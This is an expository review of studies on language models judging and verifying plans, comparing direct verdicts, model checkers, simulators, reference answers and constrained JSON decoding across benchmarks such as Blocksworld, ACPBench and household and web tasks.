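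Before each action, the agent's critic, a second call to the same model, read the history and judged whether the proposed action was valid, then approved or rejected it. Impossible actions still ended 66 per cent of the runs on solvable tasks, compared with 67 per cent without the critic. The critic rejected many proposals, and because each rejected proposal used up part of a limited number of calls, 15 per cent of the runs ran out of calls, up from 0.6 per cent. The number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, rose by a factor of 1.8.

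This critic's prompt includes a question about whether a move is safe and valid, but most of it covers when to approve a repeated action. It has no instruction to list the preconditions or write out the state. The critic also couldn't inspect the state, and the agents rarely did, with only 7.3 per cent of their actions following a fresh look at it. The prompt therefore resembles the stripped-down versions with which Gemini's critic lost most of its value. The experiment shows that adding a critic is not enough, but it didn't test the method that had worked.

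Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also prove that acting step by step need not be harder than planning ahead. An agent can ask for the full task description, work out a complete plan and then carry it out, and the call limit allowed this for every successful plan in the study. But GPT-4o scored 77.5 per cent with its best planning prompt and 40.0 per cent as an agent. The researchers suggest that agents commit to actions too early, based on beliefs about the state that they seldom check. They recommend using a sound validator to block impossible actions before they happen.

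The study had only 40 solvable tasks, each worth 2.5 points, so it could detect only large effects. No difference between a method and its baseline remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results on unsolvable tasks are clearer. The models recognized that a task had no solution in only 32 of 360 runs, and the agents with a critic never did. On solvable tasks, the models wrongly gave up in one of 1,440 runs.

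### Judging progress inside a simulator

A critic's work is easier if a program keeps track of the state. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, March 2026) tested this on 102 Blocksworld problems with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In the agentic version, Claude carried out one action at a time in a PDDL simulator, which reported the new state, listed the possible actions on request and let Claude start again. In the direct version, Claude wrote a whole plan and a validator checked it. If the plan failed, Claude received the original prompt again without feedback. Each version had 180 seconds per problem.

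| Method | Solved | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, agent | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward, a conventional planning program | 87 (85.3%) | none |

The agent solved three more problems than the direct version, at 5.7 times the cost per solution. Göbel and colleagues ran each problem only once, so the difference could be chance. The small gain is consistent with Gemini's large one because Gemini's baseline was a single attempt, while Claude's direct version could keep trying until a sound validator accepted a plan. Claude's direct version made a median of 15 attempts at the problems it failed.

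In both versions, the simulator and the validator judged whether a plan was correct, so Claude did not have to. As an agent, it had to judge whether it was getting closer to the goal and whether to continue. On six problems it stopped early after concluding that no solution existed. The direct version solved four of those six, so at least four of those conclusions were wrong. These errors are the opposite of those in the October study, where the models almost never gave up on a solvable task.

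Göbel and colleagues argue that programming agents improve more from feedback because compilers and tests show what is wrong, whereas the simulator confirms only that an action was possible. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They propose adding an estimate of the distance to the goal after each action, which would show whether better feedback helps.

Their problems also required much longer plans than Gemini's. Claude's longest reported successful plan as an agent had 186 actions, for a problem on which Fast Downward had run out of time. The plans that Bohnet and colleagues print have between 6 and 14 actions. Suppose a critic judges each action correctly 99 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent. It would accept a correct 12-action plan 89 per cent of the time, but a correct 186-action plan only 15 per cent of the time. Gemini's low rate of false negatives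 on short plans may therefore not carry over to long ones.

Single judgments can also be far less accurate than 99 per cent when a model has to interpret what happened. In *As Expected?* (November 2026), Qwen3.6-Flash compared the observed result of an action with the result it had expected. It was right in 202 of 232 cases (87 per cent) in which the action had failed and changed nothing. When the action had changed something and the model had to judge whether the change was the intended one, it was right in only 44 of 68 cases (65 per cent).

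## GPT-5 judging plans directly and through a model checker

Gemini checked its plans by doing every lookup itself. A model can also translate the plan into a form that a program can read and leave the lookups to the program. Keshav Ramani and colleagues at J.P. Morgan compared the two approaches in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (October 2025). They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on plans from PlanBench, and simplified the task by asking only whether each plan was valid, not what was wrong with it. In one version, the model read the problem and the plan and gave its verdict. In the other, it translated both for NuSMV, a model checker. This kind of program takes a description of a system and a statement about its behaviour, and works out whether the statement is true.

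### The block tower as a NuSMV model

The four-step plan for the tower of blocks (pick up b, stack b on c, pick up a, stack a on b) is short enough to translate by hand. In the method that Ramani and colleagues describe, every fact becomes a variable that is either true or false, and the starting facts supply the initial values. Each action becomes a set of guarded updates, which change a variable only if the action's preconditions hold. A counter named `stage` keeps the actions in order. The goal becomes a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic: `G` means "always" and `F` means "eventually". Part of the result would look like this:

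```
VAR
  stage  : {s0, s1, s2, s3, s4};
  on_b_c : boolean;                -- one variable per fact
ASSIGN
  init(stage)  := s0;
  init(on_b_c) := FALSE;
  next(stage) := case
    stage = s0 : s1;
    stage = s1 : s2;
    stage = s2 : s3;
    TRUE       : s4;
  esac;
  next(on_b_c) := case
    stage = s1 & holding_b & clear_c : TRUE;   -- stack b on c
    TRUE : on_b_c;                             -- otherwise no change
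  esac;
LTLSPEC F (on_a_b & on_b_c)
```

At stage s0 the hand picks up b. At s1, c is clear and the hand holds b, so `on_b_c` becomes true. The last two actions put a on b, and NuSMV reports that the formula holds. If the two middle actions are swapped, the guard for picking up block a fails because the hand is full. Block a then never leaves the table, and NuSMV returns a counterexample, a run of states in which the goal never becomes true.

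NuSMV can search systems with many possible runs, but a plan fixes what happens at every stage, so here it has only one run to follow. Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in the translation.

### A sound checker with the wrong model

NuSMV can guarantee that a model satisfies a formula, but it cannot check whether the model matches the plan or the formula matches the goal. If either is wrong, NuSMV can check the model against the formula correctly and still give a false verdict on the plan.

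The model above has a fault of this kind. The plan "pick up b, pick up a, stack b on c, pick up a, stack a on b" is the correct plan with an impossible second action added. VAL rejects it at that action. In the NuSMV version, with one more stage for the extra action, the guard fails and the action has no effect, but the counter still advances and the other four actions build the tower. The goal is eventually true, so NuSMV accepts the plan. It would also accept a plan that built the tower and then took it apart, because the goal only has to be true at some point, not at the end.

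A careful translator can avoid both errors by stopping the counter at an impossible action and requiring the goal to hold at the final stage. Whether GPT-5 did this is unclear from the published description. Ramani and colleagues report that some of GPT-5's models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent, but they don't say how many. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), a later study of translation into PDDL, scores GPT-5.5's output separately on whether it passes checks and whether it matches the benchmark's meaning.

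### Direct verdicts did better

The two error rates below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Ramani and colleagues report. "Unusable" means that errors in the translation kept NuSMV from giving a verdict. The researchers left these cases out of the score.

| Model and method | Unusable | Accuracy on the rest | False positive rate | False negative rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
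| GPT-5, direct | 0% | 99.59% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 15.27 |
| GPT-5, through NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 47.08 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0% | 80.37% | 3% | 32% | 7.86 |
| GPT-4o, through NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 40% | 54% | 15.8 |

(The paper gives no unit for the times, which are presumably seconds per plan.)

Translating for the NuSMV model checker took GPT-5 three times as long as judging plans directly and made the results worse. If the unusable cases count as failures, GPT-5 judged 89 per cent of all plans correctly through NuSMV, and GPT-4o judged 34 per cent correctly.

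GPT-5's translation errors mostly led NuSMV to reject correct plans, which is less harmful than accepting wrong ones. Out of 1,000 plans, NuSMV would have rejected about 36 correct ones and accepted about three wrong ones, with another 69 unusable. In a loop, most of these mistakes would add an extra round. GPT-4o's translation errors were much more harmful. NuSMV accepted 40 per cent of the wrong plans it judged from GPT-4o's translations, whereas GPT-4o accepted only 3 per cent when it judged plans directly, so adding NuSMV to a GPT-4o system for safety would have made the system far less safe.

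Plans that GPT-5 accepted directly were correct 99.65 per cent of the time, compared with 99.44 per cent when NuSMV accepted GPT-5's translation. For accepted plans, these results don't support Ramani and colleagues' argument that their findings show the value of formal verification over direct judgments, which have no formal guarantee. The formal method does produce a model and a formula that an engineer can read and correct. That may be worth the extra time where mistakes are serious, but only if someone reads them.

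GPT-5's direct verdicts were far more accurate than GPT-4's verdicts on Blocksworld plans in 2023. The two tests used different plans, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. GPT-5's error rate was below one per cent, which is strong evidence that language models can verify plans, at least if "verify" means being right nearly every time. GPT-5 was not sound, however, because it accepted at least one wrong plan.

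The paper doesn't give the number of plans, but the percentages for GPT-5's direct verdicts fit a set of 491 plans with one false positive and one false negative. The other rows don't fit that total, so the four tests may not have covered exactly the same plans.

The test was also easy in several respects. PlanBench has been public since 2022, so its problems may have been in GPT-5's training data. The plans were apparently short, since the paper's description numbers the stages s0 to s10. The paper doesn't break down the results by length or domain. The researchers set GPT-5's reasoning effort to low and tried only one translation prompt, with one worked example. More effort might well have improved the translations, though it could hardly have improved the direct verdicts.

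### Finding the first impossible action

Yes-or-no verdicts can be right for the wrong reason, as GPT-4's often were. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter test. In each of its 130 plan-validation questions, one action in a valid plan was replaced with an impossible one, and the model had to give the position of the first action that couldn't happen. The plans came from 13 domains. On the team's earlier multiple-choice benchmark, *ACPBench* (2024), plan validation was GPT-4o's weakest task, at 52.5 per cent.

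| Model | First impossible action found |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | 78% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53% |
| o1-preview | 26% |

OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored very poorly, but 86 per cent of its wrong answers missed by exactly one position, some too early and some too late. About 90 per cent of its answers were therefore either correct or off by one. Kokel and colleagues capped output at 1,000 tokens for most models and 4,000 for the GPT-OSS models, which left the reasoning models little room to work through a plan.

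A fairly small model did much better with a higher token limit. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same benchmark to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The model found the first impossible action in 121 of 130 cases (93.1 per cent). A version that could use a memory of earlier attempts reached 96.2 per cent.

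Huang and colleagues also had Qwen write a Python program for each question, which had to encode the problem and list the states that its actions could produce. Qwen's score on validation fell to 55.4 per cent, a larger drop than GPT-5's with NuSMV. Across the benchmark's eight tasks, most failures came from errors in Qwen's programs, which encoded the problem wrongly or listed the wrong states. The programs listed the states correctly on 325 of 1,040 questions, and the final answer was right on all 325. Listing every reachable state is much more work than checking one plan, so a simpler program that only followed the plan might have done better.

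Every plan in this test contains an impossible action, so the scores don't measure how often a model rejects correct plans. Huang and colleagues also left out the leading commercial models of the time, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, partly because of cost.

### Accuracy on longer plans

To check a long plan, a model has to track the state correctly through every action. Most evidence on how well models do this comes from related tasks. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models the formal rules of 35 games and a list of moves, and asked for the resulting state. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the state exactly right 95.6 per cent of the time after one move and 73.4 per cent after five. If each move had carried the same independent risk of error, the five-move figure would have been about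 80 per cent. Some failures were only misplaced brackets.

Unfamiliar wording hurt Gemini more on long sequences. When the researchers replaced the names in the rules with placeholders such as "term1", its score fell by 8.9 percentage points for sequences of one move and 18.1 points for sequences of ten. The effect was much smaller than that of Mystery Blocksworld on GPT-4.

Świechowski and colleagues also found that Gemini can fill in a missing rule without saying so. The rules of a trading game left out the obvious provision that a player who buys one kind of goods loses the goods held before. Gemini could point out the omission when asked, but it still applied the missing rule when it worked out the next state. A critic that makes this error judges the plan under rules it was not given.

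*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, and every model's accuracy fell as the procedures got longer. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) had models judge the records of agents that use software tools. On the longest quarter of the records, the models' accuracy dropped more at locating the first error than at judging single steps. Gemini's performance on these records got substantially worse without its thinking mode but stayed fairly stable with it.

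With careful support, however, a model can handle a long sequence. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a 196-step run in which a model computed MD5, a kind of checksum, through tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The method repeated the basic arithmetic operations and compared the answers, a check that is missing when a model only reads a plan and gives its opinion.

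Length is also only a rough measure of difficulty. A long plan can repeat one simple pattern, such as carrying balls to the next room one at a time, while the actions in a much shorter plan can interfere with each other. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically which rules should make long plans hard to check. Their results apply to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, that learn from short plans and then judge longer ones.

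Sarrof and colleagues give the example of a bag of coloured balls. If the rules allow adding red only when it is absent and removing it only when it is present, the network can tell whether red is in the bag by counting the additions and removals, which works at any length. If adding red a second time is legal but does nothing, counting is no longer enough, and the network has to find the last action that affected red. The researchers prove, within their model of training, that transformers can learn to check plans of any length in the first kind of domain, but not in some domains of the second kind.

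They then trained small networks on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high under the first set of rules and fell with length under the second. In Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, the networks did no better than chance. The networks succeeded on the longer plans after the researchers rewrote the puzzle with a separate action for every on/off combination of the affected lights, which meant eight actions for a corner light. Unlike Gemini, these networks could not write out the state before judging a plan, so the limits may not apply to a model that reasons at length. Blocksworld belongs to the easier class because picking up a block always changes every fact listed as an effect of that action. High accuracy on long Blocksworld plans would therefore be weak evidence of accuracy in domains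 where an action can leave such facts unchanged.

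## Judging household, web and everyday plans

VAL can check a Blocksworld plan because somebody has written down every rule of Blocksworld. Nobody has done this for cleaning a kitchen, shopping on a website or planning an anniversary dinner, so a critic of these plans needs common sense. Models judge such plans much better when they can see a correct answer. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' verdicts on 720 plans with their own. Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the researchers 92.22 per cent of the time when it had a reference answer and 80.83 per cent without one.

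### Judging with and without a reference answer

In one of the benchmark's tasks, a diner sends photographs of a table and a menu and asks for the total for the drinks with a 10 per cent service charge and 7 per cent tax, each person's share for a party of three, the beer's country of origin and any discount that applies. The planning model receives the request and a list of tools, such as one that reads text in images, and writes a plan with an ordered list of tool calls. Nobody runs the tools, so the judge must decide from the text whether the plan would work. It looks for six kinds of error: misunderstanding the goal, leaving part of the task undone, breaking a stated constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool, and inventing tools or facts.

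Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write the tasks and reference answers, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each reference answer is one of several workable plans, and the judge has instructions to accept any other plan that would work.

The researchers considered 413 of the 720 plans correct and 307 wrong, so a judge that accepted every plan would have agreed with them 57 per cent of the time. The error counts below are calculated from each judge's published precision and recall. Every judge had the reference answer except in the row marked otherwise.

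| Judge | Agreement | Wrong plans accepted (of 307) | Correct plans rejected (of 413) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.22% | 44 (14%) | 12 (3%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89.58% | 42 (14%) | 33 (8%) |
| GPT-5 | 88.61% | 28 (9%) | 54 (13%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no reference | 80.83% | 96 (31%) | 42 (10%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.61% | 114 (37%) | 40 (10%) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.14% | 88 (29%) | 91 (22%) |

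Without the reference, Gemini accepted more than twice as many wrong plans and rejected more than three times as many correct ones. Its approval became less useful than the 11-point drop in agreement suggests. GPT-4o gets about one in five complete plans right on this benchmark. If a planner is right one time in five, the formula used earlier for GPT-4's verdicts implies that 63 per cent of the plans Gemini accepted with a reference would be right, compared with 42 per cent of those it accepted without one.

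For a critic in a planning loop, the figures without a reference matter most, because a system planning someone's dinner has no reference answer. If it had one, it could return that answer and would not need a critic. The other rows measure how well a model grades answers when it is given a reference.

A reference probably helps because it lists the steps and tools that a complete answer needs. Without it, the judge has to work these out, and only 71.3 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's own complete plans were correct. But some of the difference may come from the labels. The researchers noted which correct plans departed from the reference, so they evidently consulted it too, and a judge given the same document would tend to apply the same requirements.

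There is little sign that judges given a reference reject good plans merely for being different. Gemini accepted 50 of 54 correct plans that took a different route from the reference, and 209 of 213 that followed it. Its lower acceptance rate for different routes is suggestive, but it rests on four rejections in each group, and GPT-5 did slightly better on the plans that took another route.

Agreement alone is also a poor basis for choosing a judge. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers less often than Gemini did, but it accepted 28 wrong plans, compared with Gemini's 44. GPT-5 would be the safer critic in a loop that stops at the first accepted plan.

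### Human labels, rubrics and reference plans

VAL derives its verdict from the rules, so it always gives the same answer for the same plan. A human label records what one or two people thought would happen, so when a model disagrees with it, the label may be wrong. If the model and the person both overlook the same missing step, their mistake counts as agreement. The labels also cover only plans that people have looked at, whereas VAL can check a new plan immediately. TravelPlanner's programs can also check new plans immediately, but only against commonsense rules that somebody could state in advance.

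How often people agree depends on the question. For *As Expected?*, two graduate students judged whether the result of an action matched a written expectation, such as whether a robot was now holding a pear. They initially disagreed on about 0.67 per cent of the pairs. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* relies on people's judgments of whether each step of a household task was necessary, which is much more a matter of opinion. The paper acknowledges that these labels are subjective and may be inconsistent, and gives no figure for agreement between annotators.

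A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller questions. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses one for 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. Each task has hidden constraints that the planner learns about only by breaking them. There may be no iron in the house, or the user may be wary of tools that get very hot. Three model judges also rate each plan from 1 to 5 on whether the household would have the tools, whether the tools could have the intended effect, whether the plan would achieve the goal, and whether it is safe. The plan passes if its average is at least 4 on each question. Safety scores of 5, 4 and 3 would pass, but 4, 4 and 3 would fail, so one point from one judge can decide the result.

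The rubric greatly affects the results. On tasks of medium difficulty, Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans satisfied every constraint in 91.21 per cent of attempts, the highest rate of the ten models. Only 34.53 per cent of its attempts also passed the rubric, which put it in sixth place. GPT-5's rate fell less, from 89.58 to 67.75 per cent, which put it first. Liu and colleagues report that human annotators' ratings were consistent with the model judges'. But the ranking still depends mostly on opinions about whether improvised household methods would work, and nobody tried them.

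Researchers can also compare a plan with one that a person wrote. This method penalises plans for being different, even when the difference is an improvement. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the user's home store. They had a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, match the steps of each model-written plan to the steps of a human one, and checked some of its output by hand. One human plan included a search for Audis made between 1992 and 2015. The model's plan for the same task gave the years as "before 2015", which the judge could rightly count as only a partial match.

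Many other mismatches were harmless or even useful. The human plans averaged about three steps, while the plans that gpt-5-nano wrote in ordinary English had five or six. gpt-5-nano split 29.5 per cent of the human steps into smaller ones. In 68 per cent of these splits, the agent could then carry out a step it could not carry out before.

The clearest evidence against the human plan as a standard comes from the agents' second attempts. After an agent had explored a website and failed, it could revise its plan once. For plans written in PDDL, the share of human steps with an exact match fell from 67.7 to 59.0 per cent after revision, and the share missing altogether rose from 2.2 to 14.5 per cent. Yet the agents completed more of their steps and more of their tasks with the revised plans. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that planning after exploring leads to plans that an agent can carry out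 more easily. A critic that compared plans with the human version would have preferred the originals. (The judge of whether a task was complete was also gpt-5-nano, so this result has its own uncertainty.)

Carrying out the plan is a stronger test than either labels or references. Sun and colleagues did this on 200 tasks from τ²-bench, which tests conversational agents in simulated environments. Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan with access to the correct actions and success criteria, but with orders not to reveal them. The planning model then revised its plan once:

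| Planning model | Plans judged correct, before → after | Average reward when carried out, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

The share of plans that Gemini 3 Pro judged correct almost doubled in every row, while the reward rose by no more than 0.07. An agent can fail to carry out a good plan, so the two columns need not rise together. But Gemini was judging revisions based on its own feedback, which probably raised its scores more than it improved the plans.

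### Missed faults and unstated gaps

The household study is the most detailed of these tests because it scores individual steps. Its plans come from TEACh, a collection of recordings in which people operate a simulated household robot. The researchers took 100 recordings of 15 tasks, with a total of 1,408 actions, and marked the errors by hand. They counted a step as an error if it was redundant, such as picking up a remote control while cooking, or if it contradicted the goal or an earlier step, such as switching off a microwave that was never on. They also counted missing steps as errors, such as never putting the sandwich together after slicing the bread.

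This standard is stricter than VAL's in one respect, since VAL accepts pointless steps in a plan that works. The researchers counted such steps as faults because they wanted short, tidy recordings for training robots.

Each judge read the goal and the list of actions, without pictures or a simulator. The next table gives its results for a single reading, then the range of its results in a loop with each of the four models as the planner that made the corrections:

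| Judge | Recall, one reading | Precision, one reading | Recall in the loop | Precision in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| Hand-written rules | 22% | 71% | not tested | not tested |

OpenAI's o4-mini found four in five errors, and 93 per cent of the steps it flagged were real errors. DeepSeek-R1 never flagged a harmless step on a single reading but missed about a third of the errors. The abstract's "up to 90% recall and 100% precision" combines the best results of these two judges, and neither achieved both. The paper also concludes that the loop improved recall without lowering precision. That is true of Gemini, but o4-mini's precision fell with every planner, and DeepSeek's recall did not improve with any.

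Even with 80 per cent recall, a judge will miss at least one error in about half of the plans that contain three, assuming it detects each error independently. The loop finished within three rounds for 96.5 per cent of the recordings, but it normally stops when the judge finds no more errors. As with GPT-4's approval of its own Blocksworld plans, that doesn't mean the plan is free of errors.

The judges tended to miss inefficiencies spread over a long stretch of the plan. If the robot picked up an object early and used it much later, they often failed to notice that it had carried the object around for no reason. The paper's recall figures combine unnecessary steps with missing ones, so they can't show how often a judge noticed a missing step. Missing steps are probably harder to notice because they don't appear in the list of actions.

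*Agent Planning Benchmark* gives indirect evidence that models often miss gaps that nobody has mentioned. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models deliberately impossible requests, 100 of each kind, and counted how often the models refused to plan. When the request itself described the obstacle, such as a compulsory check by a service that was down, the models refused 72 per cent of the time on average. When the request depended on information they didn't have, such as a phrase the user had "mentioned in our phone call earlier", they refused only 33 per cent of the time. GPT-5 followed the same pattern, at 80 and 40 per cent. In another set, where the image a request depended on had been removed, Gemini 3 Pro refused only 16 times in 100. These models were planning, not judging somebody else's plan, but a critic needs to notice the same kinds of gap.

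### Harmless steps flagged

In one recording, the goal is to set a dinner table. The robot picks up a plate and puts it on the table, then does the same with a second plate. The action list called both objects "Plate", so the judge had to infer from the goal that there were two, and it wrongly flagged the second pick-up as redundant. In the loop, the planner deletes what the judge flags, so the robot would try to put down a plate it wasn't holding, and one diner would have no plate.

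The judges also sometimes flagged preparations that a later step needed. For o4-mini, about 7 flags in 100 were wrong on a single reading, and for Llama 4 Scout about 15. (The household study calls these false positives, but in the terms used here they are closer to false negatives.)

Harmful objections are more common when a model reviews its own next step. Sun and colleagues had six open models choose the next action in a task already under way, criticise their choice and then revise it. They tested each model with two prompts, a general one and one that listed the six kinds of error. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, fewer actions were correct after the review. With the general prompt, Qwen3-VL-30B's share of correct actions fell from 68.67 to 57.33 per cent, even though its instructions included a warning in capitals not to over-correct.

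When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criticism instead, the score rose in 11 of the 12 combinations and stayed the same in the other. Claude had accepted 37 per cent of the wrong plans in the test of judges, so a separate critic can apparently give useful advice even if its verdicts are unreliable.

Self-review worked much better on complete plans. InternVL3.5-241B, the largest of the six models, raised its share of correct plans from 22 to 51.33 per cent when the prompt listed the error types, and to 28.67 per cent without the list. This is probably because most of its complete plans were wrong at first, which left many errors to correct and few correct plans to damage, whereas 79.33 per cent of its single next steps were already right. The list probably also helped because it gave the models the same six error categories that the grader used.

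### Misread changes of state

A critic can also check a plan while a robot carries it out, by looking at what each action has done. By 2024, researchers were testing vision-language models, which process images as well as text, as critics of robot behaviour. *Task Success is not Enough* (2024) is named for the problem that a robot can finish its task and still behave badly on the way.

*As Expected?* describes a narrower check for a simulated household robot. The model plans up to five actions at a time. For each action meant to change something, such as picking up an object, it also writes down what the next image should show, then compares this with the actual image after the action. It skips this check for actions that only gather information, which made up about 60 per cent of the total. In one run, the model predicted that the robot would pick up a pear from the left counter, but the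 image showed no pear, so the system dropped the remaining actions and planned again. Without the check, the robot went to the sofa and tried to put down a pear it didn't have.

The Qwen3.6-Flash results above come from 300 pairs of expectation and image. The model judged 87.07 per cent of the easy cases correctly, in which the action had failed, but only 64.71 per cent of the hard cases, in which the action had succeeded.

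The paper's precision and recall for the same 300 pairs fit exactly if all 232 failed actions were mismatches and all 68 successful ones had the expected result. In that case, all 24 mistakes on the hard cases were false alarms, in which the model reported a mismatch although the robot had done what it was supposed to do. In the 30 mistakes on the easy cases, the model accepted an action that had failed. The model was right for 82 per cent of the pairs, while always answering "mismatch" would have been right for 77 per cent. The sample would also contain no action that succeeded but had an unexpected result, such as putting the cup on the wrong shelf, so it couldn't test whether the model would detect one.

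The main difficulty was reading the images. In two simulators that report results in text, a simple measure of sentence similarity caught every mismatch in the samples, and at least 96 per cent of the mismatches it flagged were real. A message such as "That can't be moved there, because the oven isn't open" is hard to misunderstand.

Even with images, the check was useful despite being unreliable. With Qwen3.6-Flash, the robot scored 59.49 out of 100, compared with 58.10 when the model chose every action separately, and token use was 37 per cent lower. A false alarm only leads to some extra planning. If the model misses a failure, it may still detect the problem after the next action, unlike a critic that judges a finished plan only once.

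### A judge and its own model's plans

If a language model favours its own plans when it acts as a judge, a self-critique loop will accept too many of them and a benchmark will rank that model too high. Two studies found that GPT-4 approved many of its own wrong Blocksworld plans, but neither tested it on another model's plans, so they don't show whether it favours its own.

Sun and colleagues made that comparison with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. The 720 labelled plans came from 12 models, and the percentages are consistent with 60 plans from each. Gemini judged 81.7 per cent of its own plans correct and the researchers 78.3 per cent, a difference of two plans. For the other 11 models, Gemini accepted between one plan fewer and five plans more than the researchers did, and 2.4 more on average. Gemini was therefore slightly lenient towards most models, and no more lenient towards itself.

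With only 60 plans per model, the test could have missed a moderate bias. Gemini also appears to have had the reference answer, which leaves less room for favouritism than judging without one. The paper doesn't report per-model results for judging without the reference answer.

In the web study's main experiments, gpt-5-nano planned the tasks, carried them out and judged whether they had succeeded. It also judged the other two models. When all three worked from the human plans, gpt-5-nano succeeded on 36.4 per cent of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3 per cent. This order could reflect the judge's bias or a real difference in performance. The share of actions that changed nothing on the page is a partial check, because it doesn't depend on a judgement of success. Gemini had the highest share, 41.2 per cent, which fits its last place. But Claude had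 a lower share than gpt-5-nano, 25.6 per cent compared with 34.2, so favouritism could explain some of the gap between those two.

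## Turning free text into JSON

VAL and the travel planner's budget critic can't parse prose, so a reformatter first has to turn each plan into fields and values. In the 2024 travel study, nobody compared the resulting JSON with the original text. Researchers have since compared JSON output with its source text, but mostly for encyclopedia passages, documents and meeting transcripts rather than plans.

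### One dinner, four records

Here is part of an invented three-day itinerary:

> Day 2: aquarium in the morning, lunch at Pier Café (18 dollars), then a quiet night in. We're saving Harbour Grill (35 dollars) for dinner on our last day.

Suppose the critics need one JSON record per meal. A schema, which is a formal description of the fields a record must have, asks for a day from 1 to 3, a meal ("breakfast", "lunch" or "dinner"), the name of a place and a cost as a number. A reformatter could write the dinner in any of these ways:

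| Record | Parses | Fits the schema | Matches the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"day": 3, "meal": "dinner", "place": "Harbour Grill", "cost": 35` | no | no | no usable record |
| `{"day": "last", "meal": "dinner", "place": "Harbour Grill", "cost": 35}` | yes | no | yes, to a human reader |
| `{"day": 2, "meal": "dinner", "place": "Harbour Grill", "cost": 35}` | yes | yes | no |
| `{"day": 3, "meal": "dinner", "place": "Harbour Grill", "cost": 35}` | yes | yes | yes |

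The top record has no closing bracket, so a program can't read it. The next one can be read but has a word where the schema requires a number. Software can detect both problems and request another attempt.

The third record puts the dinner on the wrong day, and no format check can detect the error. The budget critic would still get the right total of 53 dollars for the two meals. A critic that checks opening times would look up the wrong evening and could reject a good plan or accept a bad one.

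### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding limits that choice. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe it as a loop, which for JSON works like this:

1. An engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what the text may look like. Some engines do most of this work during writing.
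2. Given the text so far, the engine works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar.
3. The model calculates its probabilities as usual.
4. The engine sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, and the software picks one of the others.
5. The new token joins the text, and the loop returns to step 2 until the record is complete.

Suppose the reformatter has written `{"day": ` and gives a probability of 60 per cent to a quotation mark (the start of "last"), 30 per cent to 3 and 10 per cent to 2. The schema requires a number, so the engine rules out the quotation mark and scales up the other probabilities to 75 per cent for 3 and 25 per cent for 2. Either digit fits the schema, but 2 is the wrong day, so the record will be wrong one time in four. The grammar allows both digits because it doesn't take the itinerary's meaning into account.

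Even the guarantee about the schema depends on the engine. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six engines on most of them. An engine could refuse a schema, run out of time or produce a record that didn't fit. Each cell gives the share of all schemas for which the output fitted, then the share among schemas the engine had accepted:

| Schemas | Model alone | Guidance | Outlines | OpenAI |
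|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96%, 98% | 95%, 96% | 89%, 100% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69%, 87% | 29%, 40% | 12%, 92% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41%, 69% | 3%, 6% | 9%, 100% |

The results in the first three columns come from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, while OpenAI's engine used the company's own model, so the comparison is only rough. OpenAI's engine rejected most of the large schemas but was reliable on the few it accepted. Outlines timed out on many cases. On an official test suite with 45 categories of schema feature, XGrammar, another engine, failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories but allowed invalid records in 38. A schema for one day of a trip is small by these standards, so a travel planner would have less trouble.

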